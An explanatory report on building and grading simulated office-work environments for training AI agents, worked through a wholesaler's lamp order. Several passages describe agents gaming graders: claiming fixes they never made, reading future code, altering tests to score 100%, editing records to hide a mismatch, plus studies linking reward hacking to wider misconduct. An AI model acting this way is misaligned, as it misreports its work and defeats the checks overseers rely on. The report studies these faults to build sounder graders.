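| 3 May, 9:40 | Chat | Lind to Anna Brandt: Norvik is a carton short |
| 3 May, 15:00 | Email | Norvik sends an invoice for €15,000 for order 7731 |
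| 4 May, 8:30 | Chat | Paul Weiss to Brandt: the hotel needs 490 of the wall lamps by 10 May |
| 4 May, 11:00 | Email | Brandt asks Norvik to send the missing 20 |
| 12 May | Warehouse log | Lind counts in 20 lamps |
| 13 May | Email | The wholesaler gives the hotel €500 off for the late lamps |

The agent takes over from Brandt, the head of purchasing, at 9:00 on 4 May, two hours before she wrote to Norvik. Only the first six records exist at that point.

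| Part | In this environment |
|---|---|
| Starting state | All four programs as they stood at 9:00 on 4 May, with the clock set to that time |
| Tools | Search for email, chat and the warehouse log, a form for editing orders, a mail program, and a purchasing page where another wholesaler sells the same lamp for €38 |
| Instruction | Check Norvik's invoice for order 7731, correct our records, and get the hotel its lamps on time |
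| Permitted actions | Correct orders, write to suppliers and colleagues, and spend up to €1,000, but not pay invoices or edit the warehouse log |
| Grader | Compares the order record, sent messages and purchases with a checklist the agent can't see |
| Reset | Restores every record and inbox before the next attempt |

These parts have to agree with one another. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for office work, treats each task as a contract that fixes the starting state, the permitted tools, private grading rules, the time settings and a budget. The time settings matter because an agent that looked up today's date would conclude that the hotel's deadline had passed years ago.

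In *CoworkEnv* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the request, the starting records and the checks together, so that the grader looks for the same customer and ticket that the agent can find. The tasks also include decoys. In one, the agent must find tickets that have been open for more than 48 hours, and the decoy is a newer ticket marked high priority. The wholesaler's archive probably contains decoys too, such as an older Norvik order that also arrived short.

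Without a reset, a second attempt would start with the order already corrected. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* by running every attempt in its own container, a sealed copy of the software and records. They ran 16 attempts at each task, so each task needed 16 containers.

### Joining the records

Before writing tasks, the builder needs a map that links people, documents and events. Norvik's invoice is easy to link to order 7731 because it includes the order number. Lind's chat message has no order number, so the builder has to infer the link from the supplier, the time and her job. If Norvik had made two deliveries that morning, the link would be a guess.

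*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for databases. Its software first reads the links declared in the database, such as a customer number that appears in both the customer and order tables. Where none are declared, a language model proposes links from the column names and types. The software then runs a query on each proposed link and keeps only those that return matching records. This removes links the model made up, but a coincidental match could still pass, for example if an invoice and an unrelated product both had the number 7731.

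Real archives have one advantage: the links between records come from work that people did, while designers of invented companies have to create them. *BARC-Bench* (2026) simulates several organisations, including a logistics firm. A customer's email may refer to a contract in the document store and a pricing decision in the chat. An agent can reach about 817 such items on average.

Real archives also contain rules that no longer apply. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) reproduces this by mixing a company's current rules with outdated drafts and superseded versions. The wholesaler might have a 2020 policy that lets purchasers spend €2,500 and a later one that lowers the limit to €1,000. The map has to record which policy was in force on 4 May so that the grader applies the right limit. The old policy should stay where the agent can find it, since recognising an outdated document is part of the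 job. But the agent shouldn't get the map, because it would then no longer have to do most of the searching.

### Hiding what happened next

If the agent could search the whole archive for "Norvik", it would find Brandt's 11:00 email and could copy her decision. The builder therefore hides everything after the cut-off of 9:00 on 4 May.

Filtering messages by date isn't enough, because a record can contain information added after its date. An order system usually stores the latest values, so an extract made years later would show order 7731 as complete, with all 500 lamps received by 12 May. The builder has to recover the earlier values from the system's change history, and may have to drop the task if there is none. An email thread exported as one file could have the date of its first message but include later replies. A spreadsheet created in April might have a column that someone added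 in June.

Agents do find such leaks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One researcher described a coding model that could cheat by looking at later versions of the program, which already contained the fix the model was supposed to make.

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, made the date one of three settings for a simulated company, along with the version of the company's materials and the employee's "seat", meaning the job and permissions the agent takes on. They tested the date setting on a sample company, where an agent in a quality role could not open an approval record before it took effect but could afterwards. They also deliberately planted an approval record too early, and their checks caught it. The seat matters for the wholesaler too, because an agent in Brandt's place should not be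 able to read the payroll.

Finished work can also leak the answer. In *WorkBorne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a task by who works on which files to produce which result, and use existing files as examples of the result. They clean these examples so the agent sees the expected structure but not the solution.

The cut-off can also come too early. At 8:00 on 4 May, Weiss hadn't yet mentioned the hotel's deadline. An agent starting then would have no reason to hurry, so a grader that penalised it for waiting would be unfair.

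### What the outcome can confirm

Vouteau gave Shao a similar example, an inventory order linked to records of whether the goods arrived. This approach works well for questions of fact. The warehouse counted 480 lamps, so Norvik's invoice for 500 was €600 too high, and an agent that approves it is wrong whatever else it does.

Decisions are harder to check. Brandt asked Norvik for the missing lamps, which arrived two days late and cost the wholesaler €500. Suppose the agent instead buys ten lamps from the other wholesaler for €380. Nobody placed that order, so the archive can't show whether the lamps would have reached the hotel by 10 May. The bad result of Brandt's choice doesn't prove that the agent's choice was better. Even an agent that writes to Norvik might get a different result, for example if it mentions the deadline and Norvik hurries.

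Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCorp*, raise this objection to company archives in general, citing the Spirit Airlines records as one example. An archive contains only the decisions people made and what happened next, but reinforcement learning requires an agent to try alternatives and see their results. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) concludes that judging decisions is difficult, and sometimes impossible, when the results of the alternatives are unknown. The problem grows during training, because as an agent finds new ways to handle the order, its decisions become less like those in the archive.

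A large archive helps the builder somewhat in estimating whether a decision would have worked. If the wholesaler's purchasers had placed 60 urgent orders with the other wholesaler and 54 had arrived on time, the builder could estimate a 90% chance of success. But the purchasers may have ordered only after phoning to check the stock, which would make the estimate too high for an agent that orders without checking. The lab can therefore check an agent's facts against what happened, but it can only estimate the results of most of the agent's decisions.

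### Four graders for the same task

In one possible attempt, the agent corrects the order record and asks Norvik for the missing 20 lamps without mentioning a deadline, as Brandt did. In another, it corrects the record, asks Norvik to take €600 off the invoice and buys ten lamps elsewhere. In a third, it reports the shortage accurately and claims to have fixed everything, but changes no record and sends no message to Norvik.

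The four-point checklist requires the agent to report that 20 lamps are missing, correct the record to 480, ask Norvik for the lamps or the money, and arrange for ten more lamps that could reach the hotel by 10 May.

| Grader | Asks Norvik for the lamps | Gets €600 off and buys ten elsewhere | Claims a fix but does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with Brandt's decision | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Facts found | Pass | Pass | Pass |
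| Expert's checklist | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Simulated consequence | €500 lost | €130 lost on average | At least €1,100 lost |

**Matching Brandt's decision** is the cheapest method because the archive already contains the answer, so no expert has to write one. It also gives the worst results here, because it rewards the choice that made the lamps late and rejects a better one.

**Checking the facts** is reliable when a program can look them up. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of the 24 from WorkArena, which checks the records and fields of a business program, it found none that were wrongly failed and one that was unclear. WebArena, which relies partly on matching the text of answers, had wrongly failed 5 of 23. With only 24 WorkArena attempts, a true error rate of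 about 12% could still produce no errors. The audit also covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often a grader passes bad work. A grader that checks only the facts would pass the agent that did nothing about the shortage.

**An expert's checklist** can allow for several good solutions, but someone has to write it and apply it. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 investment banking tasks with a median of 104 criteria each. Two bankers judged the work separately and agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 criteria, so even a perfect automated grader would sometimes disagree with an expert.

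About a third of the criteria were unmet, so a grader that approved everything would have been right 66% of the time. The researchers therefore scored graders on how well they identified the unmet criteria, using F1, a measure that falls when a grader misses unmet criteria or flags ones that were met. Their own grader, Gandalf, scored 0.864 out of 1 with an inexpensive model. Gandalf chooses which files to open and can run code on them, so it can check details such as whether a spreadsheet's total comes from a formula. A text copy of the sheet may show only the number.

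*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists answers, files, changed records and sent messages as possible results of office work, and a grader has to look wherever the result is. In Corecraft, Mehta and colleagues' environment, a model compares the agent's final response with the checklist. That suits questions about the content of an answer, but it probably makes the grader rely more on the agent's own account of what it did.

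Simulating consequences makes it possible to score decisions that nobody at the wholesaler made. The €130 in the table is the €80 extra for the ten lamps plus €50 for the 10% chance of losing €500 if they arrive late. On these figures, buying elsewhere beats waiting for Norvik if the other wholesaler delivers on time in more than 16% of cases, so the 90% estimate could be badly wrong without changing the ranking. If the options had closer scores, the ranking would depend much more on such guesses.

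MiniCorp shows how much work a fuller simulation takes. It models an online shop's customers as they search, see listings, click and buy, and it lets competitors respond to a price cut. It also saves the state of the business, so researchers can return to the same moment and try another decision. Zeng and colleagues warn that agents may learn patterns that exist only in the simulator. If the other wholesaler always delivered on time in the simulation, the agent might learn never to wait for a supplier.

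For the lamps, the best grader would combine a program that checks the order record, the messages and the purchases with an expert's checklist for how well the agent protected the hotel's delivery. The expert would use what happened as a guide when writing the checklist, but wouldn't treat it as the only correct answer. Hua and Lian similarly based their criteria on the outcomes of real events, and two experts with more than ten years in the industry revised anything that didn't reflect how professionals would do the work.

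### Common faults and how to find them

| Fault | In the stock order | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | "Sort out the Norvik order" could mean getting the lamps or the money | Competent people do different things when given the same instruction |
| Correct answer marked wrong | The grader looks for "480 received" and rejects "20 missing" | Experts find good work among the failed attempts |
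| Missing context | Brandt had agreed by phone not to use the other wholesaler | An expert working from the same records makes the same "mistake" |
| Human mistake as the standard | Brandt pays all €15,000 and the grader expects the agent to do so too | Brandt's own handling fails an independent expert's checklist |
| False success rewarded | The agent gets credit for writing that it has ordered the lamps | Scores rise, but the number of real orders in the system doesn't |

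Even well-known tests often reject correct answers. Of the 150 failures that Dong and colleagues re-examined, 16 were correct work and 7 came from broken tasks, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. One task was to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery information.

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, has repeatedly had faulty tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and discarded 68.3%, most often because the tests could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests.

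That share is high partly because the audit concentrated on failures. A vendor that looks for difficult tasks also ends up with a higher share of broken ones. Ooak Data advertises tasks calibrated on the latest frontier models and designed to expose their weaknesses. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are impossible and a model fails those 5 and 19 others. Impossible tasks make up 5% of the full set but 21% of the failures. If Ooak kept only the failed tasks, it would sell a much worse set than it had built. Barber and Denain's interviewees deal with this by having another person try the task without seeing the answer. Several also wanted a model to succeed at least occasionally, such as in 2% to 3% of attempts.

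Missing context is harder to notice because an incomplete set of records can look tidy. In one of Hua and Lian's tasks, agents did worse with files chosen by an expert than with everything the employee could see, even though they found the necessary evidence equally often. The expert's selection probably left out related records that the agents needed to interpret that evidence. AI-generated environments have more basic problems. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that 500 unrepaired environments had an average of 12.4 defects each. Defects that made a task impossible were among the less common kinds but the most likely to stop an agent from finishing.

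The software can fail too. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes environments that respond in ways that contradict their own rules or end a task at the wrong time. In the stock order, the mail program might accept the message to Norvik but never record it, so the grader fails an agent that did everything right.

Passing a task the agent failed is the grading error that needs the strictest precautions, because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in a place the agent could alter, then relied on the results. Dücker and colleagues guard against tampering by starting the grader only after the agent has finished, on a separate copy of the files.

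A grader should also check the agent's actions directly. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, so Veritas uses the database as the authority when it conflicts with the agent's messages. The graders in *LegacyWorld* (2026) ignore the agent's report of success and compare records from before and after the task, including records that should not have changed. In the lamp example, this comparison would catch an agent that removed the mismatch by changing the warehouse count to 500.

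Builders can find some faults before release by testing the grader on attempts whose correct score they know. Xie and colleagues require full marks for a complete attempt, zero for an empty one and a safety score of zero for one that includes a forbidden action. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) adds tests on malformed work and a search for leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues also delete individual checks from a grader to see whether any of their test attempts then gets the wrong score.

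Such tests show that a grader follows its own rules, but not that the rules are sensible. If the checklist required the agent to pay Norvik the full €15,000, an attempt that did so would get full marks in every test, so an expert still has to read the checklist. Making a grader stricter isn't a safe default, because the AI-written graders that Zhang and colleagues tested already erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

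### Effects on a model's wider behaviour

A faulty grader may teach a model bad habits that extend beyond the graded task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models that learned to game their graders also behaved worse on separate tests of misconduct. Training in environments that were harder to game reduced this effect. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models in coding tasks began to reason about the difference between passing the tests and solving the problem before they regularly exploited it. The strength of this reasoning correlated with misbehaviour in other areas, though something else in the training could have caused both.

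These experiments used graders with deliberate or known weaknesses, and the second covered only coding, so they don't show how much harm an occasional loophole in an office environment would do. But a lab that buys hundreds of environments has good reason to test the graders itself, since the damage might appear in work unrelated to purchasing.

### Three ways to build a simulated company

| | WorkWorlds | EntWorld | Corecraft |
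|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Donated records of a real pharmaceutical company, de-identified and rewritten | Databases of open-source business software | An invented online retailer of computer parts |
| What comes first | The company | The structure of the database | The tasks |
| Size | 8 tasks and 6 employee seats, two of which can see 775 files each | 1,756 tasks in six business areas | Over 2,500 entities of 14 types, 23 tools, 1,000 training tasks and 150 held-out tasks |
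| Grader | 72 criteria, most of them scored by a model | Database queries | Experts' checklists, scored by a model |

WorkWorlds is the closest to what Ooak describes, and Hua and Lian used it to test whether building the company first makes a difference. They gave three agents the same eight tasks under two conditions: with access to everything the employee could see, and with only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine.

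The agents met 68.0% of the criteria with all the files and 76.7% with the selected ones. They lost points mostly because they failed to find the necessary evidence, which they read for 72.8% of the criteria with all the files and 90.4% with the selected ones. When they had found the evidence, they did about equally well in both settings, meeting 84.2% and 82.7% of the criteria. An environment with only the relevant files therefore gives agents much less practice in searching. This supports Ooak's case for whole archives, though the experiment tested agents without training them and covered a single company. With only eight tasks, the true difference in criteria met could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points.

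Replacing one expert's selection of files with the other's also changed the score on the same task by an average of 6.6 points, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. A buyer comparing two vendors' environments could easily mistake this effect for a difference in difficulty.

EntWorld takes much less work to extend, because software derives the tasks from the database. A language model writes a template, the software fills it with real entries, and a query confirms that the task has an answer. For tasks that change data, the software tries the change, checks which records it affects and undoes it. This method could use the wholesaler's order system to produce a task such as correcting the quantity received on order 7731. It couldn't include the hotel's deadline, which appears only in a chat message, or determine whether buying elsewhere was sensible.

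In building Corecraft, Surge AI added customers, orders, warranties and other entities only where they made the tasks more varied or difficult. It also added disorder found in real archives, such as conflicting times and incomplete records. One search tool returns at most ten orders and doesn't indicate when there are more. When GPT-5.2 searched for a month's orders, it received exactly ten and treated the list as complete, even though the list went back only to the 18th. Invented companies can therefore include realistic traps. Training on Corecraft also improved a model's work on tasks it hadn't seen, which makes Corecraft a serious alternative to licensed records.

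### Cost and time

Most prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex program such as Slack. A vendor can use the same copy for many suppliers' records, so the copy's cost per environment falls with each new one. Labs pay roughly four to five times as much when a sale is exclusive.

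Hua and Lian give a more detailed breakdown of costs. Their experts spent about 110 hours writing eight tasks, locating the evidence, choosing files and checking scores. At $120 an hour, that comes to about $13,000, or $1,650 per task. Running and grading the agents cost another $5,000. A vendor wouldn't need some of this work, which was done for the experiment, but the total excludes pilot tests and fixing errors.

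At $200 to $2,000 each, 100 tasks would cost $20,000 to $200,000. The tasks could easily cost Ooak more than the records from a supplier that received $50,000. Buying cheaper tasks may not save the lab money, because a faulty task could waste the computing used to train on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the environment company Mechanize that training on a single task uses around $2,400 of computing, twelve times the price of a $200 task.

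Automation could cut these costs. Zhou and colleagues used AI models to build 7,882 environments from files on the web, with an average of 350 files in each. They paid no licence fees to companies and didn't have experts write each task, but their files lacked the private emails and chats that Ooak sells.

Ooak says it builds an environment in three weeks but hasn't said how many tasks one contains. At Hua and Lian's rate of about 14 hours per task, Ooak's 30 employees could produce roughly 230 tasks in that time if they did nothing else. But they also have to extract and de-identify records for about 70 suppliers, so Ooak must be using freelancers, relying heavily on AI to write tasks, or selling environments with few tasks. A buyer should ask which of these it does, and how many of the tasks a person has completed using only the records the agent will see.

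## Training a model on simulated office work, and testing whether it helps

A lab that trains a model on a lighting wholesaler's old orders wants the model to get better at office work in general. Several groups have trained models on simulated work and measured the effect. Nearly all of them used invented companies or public files, so their results are better evidence about Ooak's competition than about Ooak's product.

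### One training step

Most of these experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that researchers at the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, *m* is the group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are.

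Suppose an agent tries the Norvik order eight times, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Two attempts pass, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, for each pass and −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each failure. The procedure then makes the model slightly more likely to produce the text it wrote in the two passing attempts, and slightly less likely to produce the text it wrote in the six failures. It usually excludes text that came from the environment, such as search results, and limits how far the model can change in one step.

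Everything the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt included a pointless search for Norvik's phone number, that search becomes more likely too. This matters less over thousands of attempts, because pointless searches also occur in failed ones.

Rare successes count for more. If only one of the eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65. This helps a model learn from a lucky discovery, but if the grader passed that attempt by mistake, training strongly reinforces bad work.

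### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, the probability that a group contains both passes and failures is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Chance of passing | Groups with mixed results | Attempts needed per mixed group |
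|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | About 100 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | About 100 |

A lab can get more training signal from hard tasks by having the model attempt each one more times. If the model passes a task 1% of the time, 15% of groups of 16 attempts will include both passes and failures. Partial credit also helps, because an attempt that meets three of the four criteria for the lamp order gets a positive advantage if the others in its group meet only one, even though no attempt passes.

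Whether a task is useful therefore depends on the model. A much weaker model might fail nearly all the tasks that Ooak Data designs for the latest models, and learn very little. A strong model also learns less from the same tasks as it improves. The pass rate of each task is more useful to a buyer than the average. A set of 100 tasks with an average pass rate of 50% could consist of 50 that the model always passes and 50 that it always fails, and with pass-or-fail scoring the model would learn nothing from any of them.

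### Training in an invented computer shop

Mehta and colleagues used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), in Corecraft, Surge AI's simulation of an online retailer. Each attempt's score was the share of checklist criteria it met. Training lasted one epoch, a single pass through the 1,000 training tasks.

After training, the model's pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, with a pass requiring that every criterion be met. The trained model did better than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and about as well as GPT-5.1 on its high reasoning setting (36.86%), both recent models when Surge AI ran the experiment. Because the test had only 150 tasks, the true gain could be several points larger or smaller.

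The held-out tasks used the same shop and tools as the training tasks, so some of the gain could come from learning Corecraft's peculiarities, such as an order search that returns at most ten results. The tests outside Corecraft are better evidence of a general improvement.

| Outside test | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Make one correct call to a software tool | 91.5% | 93.5% |
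| BFCL Parallel | Make several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench Retail | Handle customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Complete long tasks across 32 programs | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most interesting of these tests because it is the least like Corecraft. Its 108 tasks include grading students' assignments and managing servers. After training, the model solved 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before. It also averaged 33.2 steps per task, up from 27.9, which may mean it checked its work more.

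Mehta and colleagues also compared the model's attempts at the same Corecraft tasks before and after training. One task was to find orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket. The model applied the dates inconsistently before training but compared them explicitly afterward, a habit that would be useful in almost any office.

Surge AI sells environments, so it benefits from this result. Its researchers credit Corecraft's realism, variety and expert checklists, but they left comparisons with simpler versions to future work. Any one of those features could have produced the gain, or the model might have improved as much with simpler tasks. The result is also awkward for Ooak's business in real company records, because Surge AI's staff invented the shop and its records.

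### Training in 4,783 companies made by AI

Jeong and Yoon (2026) also had AI do most of the inventing in *AGENTMERCURY*. Their system turns a short business scenario into a working simulation of a company, with several software services, databases and rules that connect them. A program then grades the agent, mostly by checking the databases. Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 environments covering 14 industries and 50 countries, without designing any of them around the tests they later used.

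The researchers trained two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and ran each test three times. The table gives the average scores before and after training with GRPO.

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 35B before | 35B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, office workflows | 12.3 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| Tau-3 Airline, customer service | 48.8 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
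| Tau-3 Retail | 70.4 | 73.6 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| Tau-3 Telecom | 92.5 | 91.9 | 49.1 | 68.9 |
| BFCL, use of software tools | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 42.5 |
| AIME 2026, competition maths | 45.9 | 56.0 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| HMMT, competition maths | 28.5 | 35.4 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.6 | 44.0 | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 22.6 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 76.5 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 85.0 |

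The models improved on almost everything, but the larger model's 20-point gain on Telecom is weak evidence that training helped. Its scores before training varied so much that one of the three runs must have scored close to zero and another close to 100, which looks more like a technical fault than a lack of skill. The smaller model got worse at customer service management, one of the eight kinds of office work in EnterpriseOps-Gym, where its score fell from 9.2 to 5.6.

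The gains in maths are surprising, since nobody had trained the models on competition problems. Practice at long business tasks may have made them reason more carefully in general. Part of the smaller model's gain may have come simply from finishing more of its answers. It hit the limit on response length less and less often during training, and a response cut off before the answer gets no marks. Jeong and Yoon did not train a comparison model on an equal number of other problems, such as programming problems, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in office work came from practising office work.

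This seriously challenges the value of real records. Jeong and Yoon have released their environments, so a lab can train on thousands of invented companies without paying a supplier, and it can generate more for the cost of computing. A model would have to learn something from licensed records that it doesn't learn from these invented companies. The larger model still scored only 28.1 on office workflows after training, so it has room to improve, but a lab might raise that score without real records by using a bigger model or better invented companies.

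*Fara-1.5* (2026), on training agents to operate computers, argues that more attempts in the same environments can't substitute for a wider range of environments. If this holds for office work, 70 suppliers in different businesses are worth far more to Ooak than one supplier with 70 times the email. AI generators would also have an advantage, because they can produce a new company in a new industry on request, though these companies may differ less than they appear to.

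Shao points out that a lab may need to buy fewer examples if a model can apply what it learns from one task to related work.

### The argument for a quality ceiling

In its February essay, Ooak Data argued that there is a limit to how good invented training data can be. A common way to make such data is to have a strong model carry out tasks and then train a weaker model to imitate it. The weaker model inherits the strong model's limitations. It also gets no examples of the confusing, half-documented workflows of real companies, because the strong model had none to learn from either. Ooak accepted that imitation works up to a point, citing a 2023 experiment in which 500 examples from GPT-4 raised a small model's score on a question-answering test by 77%.

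More recent results from imitation are consistent with a ceiling. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, had GLM-5.2 attempt 20,000 office tasks and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of its attempts. The Qwen model's average score on three tests of office work rose from 18.7 to 31.0, still below GLM-5.2's 37.8. However, GLM-5.2 has more than 20 times as many parameters, so the Qwen model might have scored lower regardless of its training data.

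The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries its own solutions and the grader picks out the good ones. The model that writes a task doesn't need to be able to solve it, because it planted the error that the agent has to find and so already has the answer.

In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with both methods and tested it on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Imitating Claude Opus 4.5 on 3,000 tasks raised the model's score from 32.4% to 45.3%, and reinforcement learning on another 1,000 tasks raised it further, to 51.0%. This was still well below the supposed ceiling, Claude Opus 4.5's own score of 72.6%.

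Both teams built their tasks around real files from the public web, a cheap compromise between licensing a company's archive and inventing a company. These files still have the odd layouts and missing entries that people left in them, but they lack the related emails.

Ooak has a better argument about the environments themselves. An AI model that invents a company will probably leave out anything it doesn't know about how offices work, and reinforcement learning can't teach an agent to handle a problem that never comes up in training. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that a substantial gap remains between synthetic environments and the real world, and warns that agents may learn habits that work only in simulation. But Ooak's environments are also simulations, even though they contain real records, and those records don't show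 how a colleague would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time.

### How well agents do office work now

Ooak Data's February essay cited OSWorld in addition to the outdated WebArena and tau-bench results. OSWorld is a 2024 test of the ability to use ordinary computer programs. The best model had completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people had completed 72.36%.

AI agents have improved a lot since 2024, when the best ones failed most of the tasks in tau-bench. On its successor, Tau-3, Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.4 on Retail and 92.5 on Telecom, but only 48.8 on Airline, before Jeong and Yoon gave it any extra training. Qwen3.5-4B is a very small model by current standards. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the tasks have changed between versions.

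Zhu and colleagues also tested several large models on office work, using ratings from August 2026 for part of the comparison. APEX-Agents has tasks from law, management consulting and investment banking, and JobBench covers the work that professionals most want to hand over to AI.

| Model | GDPval, share of marks | APEX-Agents, tasks passed | JobBench, main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.5% | 38.9% | 52.6 |
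| Kimi K3 | 91.6% | 35.5% | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.5% | 29.9% | 30.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.3% | 29.7% | 33.8 |

The scores for APEX-Agents look much worse than those for GDPval partly because an agent must meet every criterion to pass. An agent that has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria will meet all ten only 35% of the time. It does most of the work correctly, but a person still has to find its mistakes.

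Hua and Lian tested models on a real company's records, giving them access to everything the employee could see. Claude Opus 5 met 79.5% of the criteria, Grok 4.6 met 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol met 59.7%. Stronger models have come out since. Vouteau told Butcher that there is a gap between AI's reported capabilities and what happens inside businesses. These results support that view, but the gap is far smaller than the one in Ooak's essays.

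Ooak Data's *Why synthetic benchmarks are holding AI back* (2026) made a stronger case for using real records as tests. Models often do well on public tests because the questions were in their training data. In one experiment the essay cited, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in 57% of questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models. A model can't have memorised a wholesaler's private emails unless it was trained on them, so a lab that wants a valid test must keep some companies' records out of training.

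### The closest comparisons of real and invented data

There still appears to be no published comparison of training on real and invented company records. The closest substitute is a study that used Wikipedia articles. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer questions by searching a collection of articles. One copy of each model trained on about 55,000 questions about real Wikipedia articles, and another trained on the same number of questions about fictional people, such as who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent. Simple rules generated the fictional articles and questions, without any AI.

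On three tests based on the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the training questions, all four models scored higher after training on real data than after training on fiction. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 out of 100 with real data and 52.2 with fiction, up from about 31 before the training. On tests with newer articles, the advantage of real data shrank for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models.

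Two of the newer tests help explain why. They contain the same questions, but one uses real names and the other uses invented ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8 points higher with real names because it could recall some facts instead of looking them up. Training on real data widened this gap to 11 points, while training on fictional data closed it.

An agent could learn a similar shortcut from company records. After enough tasks at the wholesaler, it might stop checking the warehouse log and treat every lamp delivery from Norvik as short. Training on many companies would make this less likely. The danger may also be smaller than the Wikipedia experiment suggests, because the models had probably already been trained on Wikipedia but wouldn't have been trained on the wholesaler's email.

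Kabra and colleagues also found that more complicated questions could make training worse. When questions included added details, such as a person's hobby, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, where a rare detail led straight to the right article. The agents no longer practised breaking the question into steps. Office records are full of rare details such as order numbers, so a builder should check that one search doesn't find everything the agent needs.

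This experiment shows that a model trained on even crude fiction can learn to search nearly as well as one trained on real data, and sometimes better. Searching is a large part of office work, but the fictional worlds had no conflicting instructions or difficult colleagues, so the experiment can't show whether real records are better for teaching judgement.

Tonic.ai's *Synthetic data is all you need for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether training on an invented company helps with a real one. Tonic.ai, which sells tools for making synthetic data, had AI invent a software company with 100 employees and 1,964 emails. It then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GRPO on 1,109 questions about those emails. The model's accuracy on questions about real Enron emails rose from 81% to 86%.

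That result is useful, but Tonic.ai did not train the same model on Enron emails, so the result doesn't show that invented emails are as good as real ones. Finding a fact in an inbox is also easier than dealing with a late delivery. The invented data needed a lot of checking. Before filtering, 14% of the AI-written answers contained false claims, and the share was 30% for the more complex questions.

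### An experiment that could settle the question

A lab could compare real and simulated company data using records from 50 real companies. It would set ten companies aside for testing and build 1,000 training tasks from the other 40. It would build another 1,000 tasks from 40 invented companies in the same industries, with the same tools and the same kind of grader. It would then train one copy of a model on each set, using equal computing power, and test both copies on tasks from the ten companies set aside.

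The two task sets would need similar pass rates. Otherwise one could produce a larger gain simply because more of its tasks gave mixed results under GRPO. The lab should also train a third copy of the model on programming problems, to measure how much of any gain comes from reinforcement learning in general. It should repeat each training run several times, because chance alone can make two runs differ.

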